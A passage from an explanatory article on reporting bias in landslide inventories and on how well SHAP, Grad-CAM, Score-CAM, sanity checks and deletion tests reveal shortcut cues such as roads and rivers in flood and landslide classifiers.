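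The Ecuadorian data offer no comparable support for an effect of rivers. The researchers did not measure distance to rivers, but they did measure the area of land that drains through each point, which is large in channels and small near ridges. For every tenfold increase in this area, the odds of a landslide starting at that point fell by almost half. They suspect that their mapping method contributed to this, because they marked each landslide at its top and did not count unstable ground further down as a starting point. The same method could hide the influence of a river. If a river undercut the foot of a slope and the whole slope came down, they would mark the landslide near the ridge, perhaps hundreds of metres from the water.

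### Landslides on record because someone had to clear them

The pattern in Ecuador could also appear in a place where roads had no effect on landslides. Suppose 100 landslides occur near the roads of a valley and 100 in an equally large area far from them. The inventory contains 90 of the landslides near roads and 10 of the others, because people report landslides that get in their way. A model trained on this inventory would predict nine times as many landslides near roads.

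Steger and colleagues (2020), in *The necessity to consider the landslide data origin*, examined a landslide inventory from South Tyrol, a mountainous province of 7,400 square kilometres in northern Italy. It recorded the locations of 1,928 shallow landslides, all of which had led to an intervention, for instance by the road service or the geological office, so a landslide on a remote slope that threatened nothing was unlikely to be included. The researchers considered the concentration of landslides near roads and paths "very likely a data collection effect".

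The researchers built three models and scored each by its AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen landslide location higher than a randomly chosen location without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. For the first model, they followed common practice and did not account for where the data came from. It scored 0.86 on areas left out of training, and its most influential variables were distance to streets and paths, elevation and slope. The researchers still rejected its map as highly biased.

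For the second model, the researchers tried to separate where landslides occur from where they are reported. They let the model estimate the effects of all the variables, then set the effects they attributed to data collection to zero when drawing the map. The score fell to 0.61, and the map showed much the same susceptibility on all the hillsides. They called the correction unsuccessful. Variables such as altitude influenced both where slopes fail and where people intervene, so removing the bias also removed useful information.

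The fall from 0.86 to 0.61 therefore doesn't measure the bias. If some roads in South Tyrol do undercut slopes, setting the effect of distance to zero removed a real cause of landslides along with the bias. The researchers also scored both models against the same one-sided inventory, where a correct warning about a remote slope counts as a mistake if nobody has recorded a landslide there. The argument for a reporting effect rests mainly on how the authorities compiled the inventory, and the scores alone could not have established it.

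With the third model, the researchers changed the claim instead of the data. They presented the map as showing where the authorities are likely to have to intervene, rather than where slopes are likely to fail. This model scored 0.87 on areas left out of training. The researchers also tested it on 64 landslides that caused damage in a storm in November 2019, and reported a prediction rate of 0.95. Distance to a road is a suitable variable for this purpose, because a landslide that blocks a road requires intervention and one on an empty slope often doesn't.

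The first South Tyrolean model and the better of the two models from Ecuador look almost the same from their results:

| | Southern Ecuador | South Tyrol, first model |
|---|---|---|
| How landslides entered the data | Researchers searched a strip of 300 metres on both sides of the highways | Authorities had to intervene |
| Most influential variable | Distance to highway | Distance to streets and paths |
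| AUROC on areas left out of training | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| How the researchers explain the road effect | Undercutting, added weight and poor drainage | Very likely data collection |

Testing on a held-out event would not reveal the difference if the road service also compiled the new list. The 64 landslides from the 2019 storm had all caused damage, so they were a fair test of the third model, but they could not show whether the first model's predictions were wrong for slopes where a landslide would damage nothing.

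A gap in an inventory can even make a model look better. Researchers showed this by taking 591 mapped landslides in Lower Austria and deleting 80 per cent of those in forests. A model trained with land cover as an input then rated forests as very safe. It scored higher on the incomplete inventory than a model without land cover, but was worse at predicting the original landslides. Real projects usually have no complete inventory, so only the score on the incomplete one is available.

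Landslide records can be biased towards roads even if no road service collected them. Geologists who map landslides on foot depend on which slopes they can reach and see, as Bornaetxea, Rossi and colleagues (2018) note in *Effective surveyed area and its role in statistical landslide susceptibility assessments*. Roads help with both. Records can also differ between administrative regions. In *Landslide susceptibility maps of Italy*, Loche, Alvioli and colleagues (2022) used a national inventory assembled from twenty smaller ones. They gave each region its own baseline in their model, and the results suggested that some regions had recorded landslides in more detail than others. They also tried leaving the poorly mapped regions out when fitting the model and predicting landslides there from the rest. This can reduce differences between regions, but if surveyors in every region worked mostly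 from the road, all of them still share that bias.

### SHAP and the distance to a road

Susceptibility models have no photograph on which to lay a heatmap, so researchers often explain them with SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations. SHAP divides the difference between a particular prediction and the model's average prediction among the input variables. Write $v(S)$ for the prediction to expect if only the variables in the set $S$ are known, and $n$ for the number of variables in the full set $N$. The share of variable $i$ is

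$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The term in square brackets is the change in the prediction when variable $i$ becomes known. The fraction in front makes the sum an average over all the orders in which the variables could become known.

For example, a model with two variables, steepness and distance to the road, might have an average prediction of 0.2. For a certain place, it predicts 0.3 with only steepness, 0.6 with only distance, and 0.8 with both. Distance adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its share is the mean, 0.45. Steepness adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its share is 0.15. The two shares add up to 0.6, the difference between 0.8 and the average prediction of 0.2.

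Distance to the road is clearly the more important variable for this model. But SHAP values are calculated using only the model's predictions, which would be the same whether the road caused the landslide by undercutting the slope or just brought the person who reported it. A high SHAP value for distance to a road would describe the model correctly in both cases.

Pradhan, Dikshit and colleagues (2023), in *An explainable AI (XAI) model for landslide susceptibility modeling*, applied SHAP to a convolutional network for the Cheongju region of South Korea. They used 519 landslides and 16 variables, and the network was 89 per cent accurate on the 30 per cent of the data kept for testing. In the SHAP results, steeper slopes raised the predicted susceptibility and higher altitude lowered it.

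The Korean study did not include distance to a road or river among its 16 variables, so SHAP could not rank either. Roads may still have influenced the model. In mountainous country, roads and houses tend to be on lower ground, so a network without a road variable can partly substitute altitude or land use. SHAP would then assign that importance to altitude. Steger and colleagues also found more recorded landslides at lower altitudes in South Tyrol, and thought data collection was most likely at least part of the reason. In Ecuador, where the researchers had searched the whole strip and accounted for distance to the highway, the odds of a landslide rose with elevation. The three regions differ in many other ways, but the comparison is a reason not to assume that the Korean result is purely geological.

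For the Korean inventory, Pradhan and colleagues took landslide locations from Korea Forest Service records and interpreted aerial images from before and after each event. This is partly reassuring, because aerial images can show landslides that nobody could see from a road. But if the researchers used the images mainly to outline landslides already on record, the inventory would still miss remote landslides that nobody had reported. So neither the inventory nor the SHAP values can rule out a mapping bias.

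SHAP can also reinforce such a bias if researchers use it to choose variables. Abdelkader and Csámer (2025), in *Improving Landslide Susceptibility Mapping with Explainable AI*, mapped susceptibility in an arid region east of Cairo with 183 landslides and 14 variables. They used SHAP to select variables, and the resulting models had an AUROC of up to 0.96. They say that SHAP helped to identify "key factors driving susceptibility". That is true only if the variables that predict the inventory also make slopes fail. With the South Tyrolean data, the same procedure would probably have kept distance to roads and discarded less predictive variables that are more informative about the slope.

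### Bare ground with and without a landslide

Detectors that work from images depend less on such lists, because a person can usually see the scar and label it. But they have difficulty telling fresh landslides from road cuts, quarries, ploughed fields and rivers that have shifted their gravel, because all of these strip away plants and expose soil and rock.

A common measure of vegetation, the normalised difference vegetation index (NDVI), shows how similar these surfaces can be. It compares near-infrared light, which healthy leaves reflect strongly, with red light, which they absorb:

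$$\mathrm{NDVI} = \frac{\text{near-infrared} - \text{red}}{\text{near-infrared} + \text{red}}$$

A forest that reflects 45 per cent of near-infrared light and 5 per cent of red light has a vegetation index of 0.8. Bare soil that reflects 30 per cent of near-infrared and 25 per cent of red has an index of about 0.09, whether it lies in a landslide scar or beside a new road. A detector that relied mainly on missing vegetation would find most fresh landslides in forests but also raise false alarms at road cuts and gravel banks.

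Heat on a riverbed is particularly hard to interpret. Landslide debris often enters a stream and travels down its channel, so the heat may lie on direct evidence of a landslide. But a flood without a landslide can also strip the banks and leave fresh gravel, which looks much the same from above.

Heatmap research on landslides has mostly tested whether the heat falls in the right place. In August 2010, landslides killed many people in the Gündoğdu area of Rize, on Turkey's Black Sea coast. Researchers trained four networks on aircraft images of the area, with scenes without landslides as a separate class, and two of the networks were more than 90 per cent successful. They then compared Grad-CAM with two related methods, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM. Grad-CAM++ uses the gradients differently to calculate each feature map's weight, which helps when an image contains several objects of the same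 kind. Score-CAM uses no gradients and instead masks the image with each feature map, then weights the map by the masked image's class score.

The researchers judged Grad-CAM and Score-CAM the best at locating landslides. They were judging where the heat falls, which doesn't show whether the networks could tell a scar from the road cut beside it. If both lie in the same cell, none of the three methods can separate them. The landslides also came from a single event in one small area. If most of them lay above roads while the other scenes showed unbroken forest, a network could have used the roads and scored just as well.

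Measuring the overlap between heat and landslide is stricter than judging by eye, but heat on a road can still count as overlap. In satellite images from Bijie, in southern China, researchers drew a rectangle around each landslide and compared it with the region that each network's heatmap highlighted. The five networks with the best overlap emphasised different parts of the same scene. The usual measure of overlap is the area shared by the two regions divided by the total area they cover. If a rectangle contains 60 cells of landslide scar and 40 cells of road at its foot, heat on only the 40 road cells gives an overlap of 0.4, and so does heat on only 40 cells of the scar. An outline of the scar alone would distinguish the two cases, because heat on the road would then have an overlap of zero.

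An earlier image helps distinguish landslides from roads that were already there. An old road cut has a vegetation index of about 0.09 in both images, while the index of a forested slope that has failed drops from 0.8 to 0.09. But a road built between the two dates, or a riverbank stripped by a flood, produces the same drop. Old landslides can be missed because plants grow back over them. Jiang and colleagues' network for the transport corridor between Sichuan and Tibet reached a pixel accuracy of about 88 per cent on new landslides and 76 per cent on old ones. Regrowth may explain the difference, although the network also had few old landslides to learn from.

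Radar can provide evidence that doesn't depend on how the ground looks. Satellites send out microwaves and record the phase of the returning wave, which is its position within the cycle. If the ground moves between two passes, the phase changes. Jiang and colleagues explain that this can reveal movements of millimetres to centimetres, which distinguish a slope creeping towards failure from a bare but stable road cut. The method is less reliable in dense vegetation and on steep terrain, where many landslides occur.

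## Experiments in which the false cue was planted

None of the flood and landslide researchers could check a heatmap against the cues their network used, because nobody knew what those cues were. Other researchers avoid this problem by planting a false cue. They add an artefact, such as a small text label, to the training images of one class, so that a network can recognise the class by the artefact alone. They then confirm that the network relies on the artefact and test whether a heatmap would have revealed this.

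In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted false cues in three image-classification tasks. The networks had to sort X-rays of children's hands into five stages of development, X-rays of knees into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of dogs into ten breeds. The researchers planted one artefact at a time: a hospital's text tag, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. They call the blur non-visible. A viewer could in principle see it, but it adds no distinct object to the image.

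To confirm that a network relied on the artefact, they calculated a "spurious score". Write $f(x)$ for the class that the network gives to image $x$, $j$ for the class that carried the artefact in training, and $x+c$ for the same image with the artefact added. The score is

$$P\big(f(x+c)=j \;\big|\; f(x)\neq j\big)$$

Suppose the tag appeared only on X-rays of children before puberty. If a network assigns 100 untagged X-rays to other stages, and adding the tag switches 90 of them to "before puberty", the score is 0.9. The researchers counted a network as reliant if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every artefact and every class.

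The spurious score is a counterfactual test that doesn't use heatmaps. It measures whether the prediction changes when one element of an image is changed. The researchers therefore already knew whether the model relied on the planted cue before they examined the explanations.

### What the explanations revealed

Adebayo and colleagues tested heatmaps and two other kinds of explanation, concept activation and training-image ranking. In concept activation, the user collects images of something they can name, such as a hospital tag. The method then measures how the class score changes when the network's internal values shift in the direction typical of those images. Training-image ranking estimates which training images most influenced the network's error on a given picture.

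| Explanation | User suspects the tag or stripes | User suspects the blur | User suspects nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | Mostly reveal the cue | Show little sign of it | Give no reliable warning |
| Concept activation | Reveals the cue | Doesn't reveal it | Gives no warning |
| Training-image ranking | Reveals the cue if the user starts from an image that contains it | Same | Gives no warning |

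Someone who suspects that a classifier relies on the tag can pick out tagged X-rays and ask for the heatmap of the right class. Someone with no suspicion may never look at a tagged X-ray, and the heatmap of an untagged one can't highlight the tag. Hsu and Li (2023), in *Explainable GeoAI*, a comparison of heatmap methods for recognising natural features in geographic images, write that explaining individual decisions requires no hypothesis in advance and so allows the discovery of unknown patterns. The experiments with planted artefacts directly test this claim, and the results were poor.

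Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps using structural similarity, a measure that equals 1 for identical pictures. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They first compared each reliant network's heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the artefact. With the tag, the four heatmap methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 on the hand X-rays and between 0.71 and 0.88 on the dogs. With the blur, no method scored above 0.35 on any task, so the heatmaps missed an artefact that these networks did rely on.

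To imitate a user with no suspicion, the researchers compared reliant and normal networks on images without the artefact. High similarity would mean that the heatmaps didn't reveal the reliance. For networks that relied on the hospital tag, one method scored between 0.64 and 0.75, but the other three scored only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak similarity on the researchers' scale. The reliant networks' heatmaps therefore looked different, though the tables don't show how much two normal networks would differ from each other. The researchers' pessimism still seems justified for practical use, because an auditor usually has no normal network for comparison, and a slightly unusual heatmap of an untagged hand would not make anyone suspect a hospital tag.

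### Heat on a tag that the network ignored

The heatmaps also gave false alarms. When Adebayo and colleagues showed tagged images to the normal networks, the heatmaps often marked the tag, even though the networks' predictions hardly ever depended on it. The table shows how similar the heatmaps for the dog photographs were to the ideal "tag only" heatmap.

| Heatmap method | How it works | Network that relies on the tag | Normal network |
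|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how the class score responds to each pixel | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | Averages the gradients of noisy copies of the image | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | Adds up gradients as the image brightens from black | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | Discards negative gradients on the way back through the network | 0.88 | 0.81 |

With the plain gradient, the heatmap from the network that ignored the tag was slightly closer to the "tag only" heatmap than the one from the network that depended on it. The gap was wider on the hand X-rays, where Integrated Gradients scored 0.67 for the network that relied on the tag and 0.46 for the normal one. Even there, without a second network for comparison, heat on the tag would be weak evidence that a network relied on it.

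The study did not include Grad-CAM, which produced most of the flood heatmaps, so these figures don't carry over directly.

### Two hundred people judge a dog classifier

The researchers then asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half of the participants had trained a model themselves. They were split into two groups, and only one knew that the model might rely on spurious cues. Within each group, some participants saw only the predictions, and others also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, concept scores or influential training images.

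In the group without the warning, the median rating for a model that relied on the cue was 4 with predictions alone and 3 with any of the explanations. The explanations made people more cautious, but 3 is the middle of the scale, so they did not clearly reject the model. With the warning, the median for heatmaps was still 3. Only the participants shown concept scores, which name the cue in words, had a median of 2.

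*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which people studied a classifier's decisions and then tried to predict new ones. Uninformative explanations made their predictions less accurate, which suggests that giving people a wrong explanation is worse than giving them none.

### A trained classifier instead of a human reader

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They tested whether explanations contain any information about a planted cue, even if people can't see it, by training a second classifier to predict from an explanation whether it came from a network that relied on the cue.

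For each of three artefacts (a small square, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image), they trained 100 reliant networks and 100 normal ones to recognise simple computer-generated shapes. They then trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, so explanations from a method that scores 0.5 probably contain no usable information.

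The idea comes from information theory. If the second classifier is as good as it can be, its average loss in bits is

$$\ell \approx 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of explanations are. If reliant and normal networks produce the same explanations, the divergence is 0 and the classifier has to guess. If their explanations never overlap, it is 1 and the classifier is always right. In practice the classifiers were rarely good enough for this formula, so Cardozo and colleagues used accuracy instead.

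| Explanation | First set of shapes (dSprites) | Second set of shapes (3dshapes) |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (Integrated Gradients) | 0.72 to 0.83 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Influential training images | 0.80 to 0.89 | 0.68 to 0.87 |
| Concepts | 0.71 to 0.74 | 0.57 to 0.72 |

The most surprising score came from heatmaps of images that contained no square and belonged to a class never paired with it. On the second set of shapes, the classifier was 100 per cent accurate at identifying from these heatmaps which networks relied on the square. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in the heatmaps that would have helped a person do the same.

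The two verdicts are compatible. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether a heatmap would alert a user, while Cardozo and colleagues asked whether a classifier could extract the information after training on 140 networks with known answers. All of those networks came from an experiment with the same artefact as the test. The artefact was "unknown" only in that nobody specified where the classifier should look. Auditing a flood classifier this way would first require training dozens of networks that rely on rivers and dozens that don't, and using another test to tell them apart. The test images were also simple shapes on plain backgrounds, which are much easier than images of a flooded town.

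Cardozo and colleagues have a stronger case against structural similarity as a measure. When they replaced the heatmaps with noise, which contains no information about the network, the structural similarity scores were still 0.97 or more. Adebayo and colleagues had estimated that two random images score close to zero. The results may differ because of the scale of the values, since the formula contains constants that push the score towards 1 when both images vary little. Either way, a similarity of 0.7 is hard to interpret without a baseline from the same images.

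### Scrambling the network

A more basic check is whether the heatmap depends on the trained network at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. If the heatmap stays the same, it can't be explaining anything the network has learned. For the same reason, they also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels.

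As a warning, they showed that an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without using a network, produces images strikingly similar to some heatmaps. Guided Backpropagation failed the check because its heatmaps hardly changed as the researchers scrambled the network's weights. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with finer pixel-level detail, also failed. It was the method that had brought out the tiger cat's stripes, so the stripes in that heatmap may have come more from the photograph than from what the network had learned.

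Plain Grad-CAM passed, which is good news for the flood heatmaps, but the pass means less than it may seem to. Models A and B, the invented water detector and flood detector, both multiply the mean of their feature map by a weight of 1. Replacing that weight with a random value of −0.5 makes every cell in the Grad-CAM sum negative or zero. ReLU then sets the negative values to zero, so both heatmaps go from red on the left to completely blank. Grad-CAM therefore passes for both models, even though a reader still can't tell the models apart from their original heatmaps.

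Failing the check can also be misleading. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that in many test images the only object is the one that determines the label. An untrained network may respond to that object too, so its heatmap agrees with the trained network's because both correctly highlight the object. They therefore joined pairs of photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group. The trained network's heatmap highlighted the espresso, while an untrained network's covered both objects. Guided Backpropagation now passed the check. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the check may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

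Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. A method that produced random noise would score very well, because its heatmaps change every time. Scrambling only the top layers also leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers don't respond to a smooth lake surface, no set of weights above them can make the lake affect the output, so a faithful heatmap should leave it blank both before and after the scrambling.

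Researchers now draw weaker conclusions from the check. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls it necessary but not sufficient, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it as one of several complementary tests. In a paper on floods, passing the check would rule out the worst case, in which the heatmap does little more than detect edges, but it would not show that the classifier uses rivers as a cue.

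### Watermarks that carried no information

The most worrying recent result concerns false alarms and comes from *Feature salience*, in which Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark covered part of the image in 80 per cent of the dog pictures and 20 per cent of the cat pictures, so it was a useful cue. In the second, it appeared on half of the pictures of each animal. In the third, the training pictures had no watermark.

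The first group of networks learned the shortcut. Their AUROC was 0.92 on pictures with the same pattern of watermarks, but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. If heatmaps show what a network has learned, these networks should have produced much more heat on the watermark than the other networks did.

The watermarked area received about twice the image's average heat, whether the watermark had been a useful cue in training, had been evenly spread over both classes, or had been absent. When the same picture had no watermark, that area received about average heat. The presence of a watermark explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in the ratio of the area's heat to the image average, depending on the heatmap method. Whether the watermark had been a useful cue or evenly spread explained only 2 to 3 per cent. The networks that had never seen a watermark in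 training produced the most heat on it.

In a prominent success for heatmaps, earlier researchers found heat on a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses. Counting watermarks in each class established that this was a shortcut, because the watermark was much more common on horses than on cars. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) is right that heatmap audits have repeatedly uncovered hidden faults in accurate models. But going by the evidence from Clark and colleagues, this heatmap might have looked much the same if the watermark had been harmless.

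Clark and colleagues also reversed the colour code, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones. The pictures looked the same, and the retrained networks were about as accurate. But for two of the five heatmap methods, the watermark now received less heat than the same area did without it. Reversing the code could presumably also change whether a pale road or a dark river receives more heat, for reasons unrelated to floods or landslides.

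This result has limits. The researchers ignored the sign of the heat, so they counted evidence for "dog" and evidence against it alike. They did not test Grad-CAM, which uses late feature maps and may be less sensitive to the brightness of individual pixels. Some of the heat may also have been correct. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that marks all and only the regions that substantially influence the output. The networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse on pictures that had them, so the watermark influenced their output even though they never learned to use it as a cue. A river could likewise affect a flood classifier's output without being a shortcut the classifier had learned.

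*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) gives a small example of Grad-CAM failing to show the cause of an error. A network that had learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch misclassified a sheep without the patch, and Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the animal. The error occurred because the patch was missing, and no heatmap of that photograph could mark something absent from it. Similarly, a classifier that has learned to rely on rivers might miss a flooded field with no river in view, and the heatmap would show only the field.

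### Looking for a pattern in many heatmaps

Some researchers have stopped relying on single overlays. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) notes that even a shortcut that a model uses consistently may not show up in every explanation. Its method divides each image into labelled segments and records the average heat on each, so that hundreds of images can be compared. For drone photographs, the segments could be roads, roofs, vegetation and water. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues, 2025) also pools heatmaps, and criticises the usual audits for going image by image and assuming that people can see the cue.

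Pooling has worked well on sound recordings. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) collected the moments that mattered to a classifier and grouped them into recurring sounds for people to review. This reliably exposed planted shortcuts, such as using laughter to predict applause. The result is encouraging because laughter plausibly accompanies applause, much as a river accompanies a flood. But floodwater and river water might well end up in the same group, whereas laughter and applause are different sounds with different names.

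Pooling heatmaps also can't correct a bias they all share. If a method gives extra heat to bright objects with sharp edges, such as roads, averaging over a thousand images will reduce the noise but still show roads as important, even if the classifier doesn't use them.

Other researchers still treat heat as a direct measure of reliance. In *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied classes with few training images, such as speedboats, where the heat drifts to the sea. They trained networks to produce compact, connected heat for such classes, and accuracy improved. That supports using the technique, but it doesn't show that they diagnosed the shortcut correctly, because the extra constraint may help for other reasons. The preference for compact heat would also suit floods poorly, since a correct heatmap of a flooded plain might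 cover most of the frame.

### How far this applies to roads and rivers

Like the hospital tag, roads and rivers are visible and easy to name, so an auditor can suspect them in advance, choose photographs that contain them and check the heatmap for the "flood" or "landslide" class. Heatmaps did best under these conditions in the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues. Disaster photographs can also contain cues similar to the blur, such as haze, compression or the effects of a particular survey flight's camera, and a heatmap would probably miss those.

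Roads and rivers are harder cases than the hospital tag in another respect. Readers would see at once that heat on a tag is wrong, but they may not question heat on a river or a tumour, because it looks right. This is an inference, since the user study by Adebayo and colleagues did not vary how plausible the cue was. It fits the behaviour of the flood researchers who took heat on water as confirmation, but they were judging their own models.

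Heat on a river is also weaker evidence of a shortcut than it appears, because heatmaps can highlight the river even when the classifier doesn't rely on it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all flood classifiers rely on rivers, and that heat falls on the river for 90 per cent of these and 70 per cent of the others. An auditor who sees heat on a river should then raise the probability of a shortcut from 50 per cent to only 56 per cent. If the rates were 90 and 10 per cent, the probability would rise to 90 per cent. Nobody has measured these rates for flood or landslide classifiers.

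The spurious score would be more informative, because it depends on the predictions alone. An auditor would add a river to photographs of dry land and count how many predictions changed to flood. But a river is harder to add than a hospital tag, because it has to fit the terrain, and a clumsy edit could change the prediction by itself.

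## Deleting the highlighted regions of a satellite image

Covering a river in an image is easier than adding a convincing one. If a heatmap correctly identifies the regions that matter, covering them should change the classifier's output more than covering other regions does. Few researchers who work with satellite or aerial images run numerical tests like this. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025) cites a review of about 200 publications in the field, only 16 of which used a numerical measure to assess their explanations.

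In *From Prediction to Explanation*, Warnke and Runfola (2025) deleted the highlighted regions from thousands of satellite images of cities, measured how much accuracy their network lost, and then tried to establish what the regions contained. The network predicts riots and protests, not natural disasters, but the test is still useful here.

### Pictures taken before the crowd arrived

Each image covers one square kilometre at three to four metres per pixel. The "riot" images show a neighbourhood 24 to 48 hours before a riot or protest. For each of them, the researchers cut a "non-riot" image from another urban part of the same satellite scene, so that the classifier could not use differences in season or sensor to separate the two classes. They collected 32,548 images from 24 countries, half of them riot images. They trained ResNet18, a widely used 18-layer convolutional network, on 80 per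 cent of the images, and it classified 89.4 per cent of the other 6,490 correctly.

These images were taken before the crowd gathered, so they contain no direct evidence of unrest and the network could use only context. Some of that context may be causal, such as a large square where a crowd can assemble, but some may be spurious. As with the South Tyrolean landslides, the problem is in the records: the event database relies mainly on news reports, and protests in districts with many journalists are more likely to be recorded.

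The network may also have learned to recognise particular places. One district of Karachi appears 278 times in the full collection, on different dates. The researchers held back a fifth of each country's images for testing, but they don't mention keeping all the images of one place in either the training set or the test set. An earlier experiment of theirs used only one riot image and one non-riot image per location, and accuracy was about 65 per cent. That network also had about a fifteenth as many images, so it is hard to tell whether accuracy was lower because the network couldn't rely on recognising places or because it had less data.

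### How Score-CAM weights the feature maps

The heatmaps came from Score-CAM, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Score-CAM*. Like Grad-CAM, it adds up the feature maps of a late layer, but it finds their weights by experiment. It enlarges one feature map to the size of the photograph and rescales its values to run from 0 to 1. It then multiplies the photograph by this mask, which keeps the areas where the map is high and darkens the rest. The network classifies the masked photograph, and the resulting class score determines the weight of the map:

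$$\alpha_k^c = f^c(X \circ H^k) - f^c(X_b)$$

Here $X$ is the photograph, $H^k$ is the mask made from feature map $k$, $\circ$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, $f^c$ is the score for class $c$, and $X_b$ is a baseline image, such as a black one. Score-CAM repeats this calculation for every feature map, rescales the weights to add up to one, and forms the same kind of weighted sum as Grad-CAM. A layer with 512 feature maps therefore needs 512 masked photographs for a single heatmap.

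Gradients can be misleading when a score has levelled off. If a flood score stops rising once a quarter of the frame is water, adding a little water to a half-flooded picture doesn't change the score. The gradient is then zero, although the score would fall sharply if the water were removed. Wang and colleagues illustrate a related fault with three feature maps to which Grad-CAM gave weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021. The map with the highest weight, which covered a head, raised the class score least when only its region stayed visible.

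Score-CAM would still not distinguish model A, the invented water detector, from model B, the invented flood detector. Each model has only one feature map, and changing the map's weight can't change its pattern.

### Blacking out 1.6 per cent of the image

Warnke and Runfola blacked out every pixel with a heat value of 0.8 or more by setting it to zero. On average, this removed 1.6 per cent of the image, an area equal to a square about 126 metres wide. They then ran the same network on the altered images.

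| | Original images | Highlighted regions blacked out |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89.4% | 68.5% |
| Riot images recognised, of 3,245 | 2,903 | 1,607 |
| Non-riot images recognised, of 3,245 | 2,900 | 2,841 |

Nearly all of the loss came from the riot images. The confidence score fell sharply for about half of the riot images the network had recognised and hardly changed for the other half. The researchers infer that the network outputs "non-riot" by default and switches to "riot" when it detects certain features.

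That split is partly a result of the design. The researchers tried thresholds in steps of 0.05 and chose 0.8 because the network then recognised about half of the riot images. A lower threshold would have blacked out more of each image and reduced accuracy further. The split is therefore less informative than how small an area was deleted to produce it.

The drop in accuracy also varied by country. Accuracy fell from 83.9 to 53.6 per cent in the United Kingdom, but only from 94.4 to 82.2 per cent in Iran. The UK results come from about 110 test images. The researchers found no relation between a country's original accuracy and the size of its drop. They concluded that Score-CAM does not consistently locate the important regions.

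### A region the network needs can still be a bad cue

When the score falls because a region is missing, the model depends on that region, but the region may not be a valid cue. A classifier that relies on a river shortcut also fails without the river. In the invented photograph of a river over its banks, blacking out the water on the left changes both models' feature maps from 4, 0, 4, 0 to all zeros. Both scores drop from 2 to 0 and both alarms stop, although only model B recognises a flood.

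The usual form of the test was designed to evaluate the heatmap, not the cue. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) defined a deletion test, which removes pixels from hottest to coolest and plots the class score against the fraction removed. A good heatmap makes the score fall steeply, which leaves a small area under the curve. Their insertion test starts from an empty or blurred picture and adds the hottest pixels first, so a larger area is better. On 2,000 photographs, Wang and colleagues reported deletion areas of 0.077 for Score-CAM and 0.089 for Grad-CAM, and insertion areas of 0.386 and 0.357, respectively.

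Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If a researcher compares the heatmap with a box drawn around the car, heat on the road counts as an error. But if the network uses the road to recognise cars, the heat is correct, and they want a test that counts it as correct. A flood heatmap could therefore score very well in a deletion test because it marks the river that the classifier wrongly relies on.

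The unrest study has the same limit. Blacking out the highlighted spot would lower the riot score whether the spot is a square where crowds gather or a landmark the network uses to identify that district of Karachi.

### When the patch itself changes the answer

The conclusion that the model depends on the region needs a further check, since the score may fall because of the patch itself rather than the loss of what it hides. A uniform black or grey patch is unlike anything in the training images, and networks are unreliable on unfamiliar input.

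Deleting a region may also raise the classifier's score. When Klotz and colleagues blacked out a rectangle that covered part of the farmland in a satellite image, the score for "agricultural land" rose from 0.90 to 0.99. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a patch can introduce false evidence. For example, if the visible part of a picture happens to be oval, a classifier may call it a balloon. Similarly, a patch that exactly covers a river keeps the river's winding outline, so a classifier that recognises rivers by their shape might still respond to it.

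Warnke and Runfola compared the altered images only with the originals. Their non-riot images provide a partial check. These also received black patches, and the network still classified most of them correctly, so the patches did not make every prediction unreliable. The patches could still have pushed predictions towards "non-riot", which would not cause errors on non-riot images. But the number of non-riot images that the network mistook for riots rose from 345 to 404, so a general push towards "non-riot" probably doesn't explain the whole loss, though it could explain part of it.

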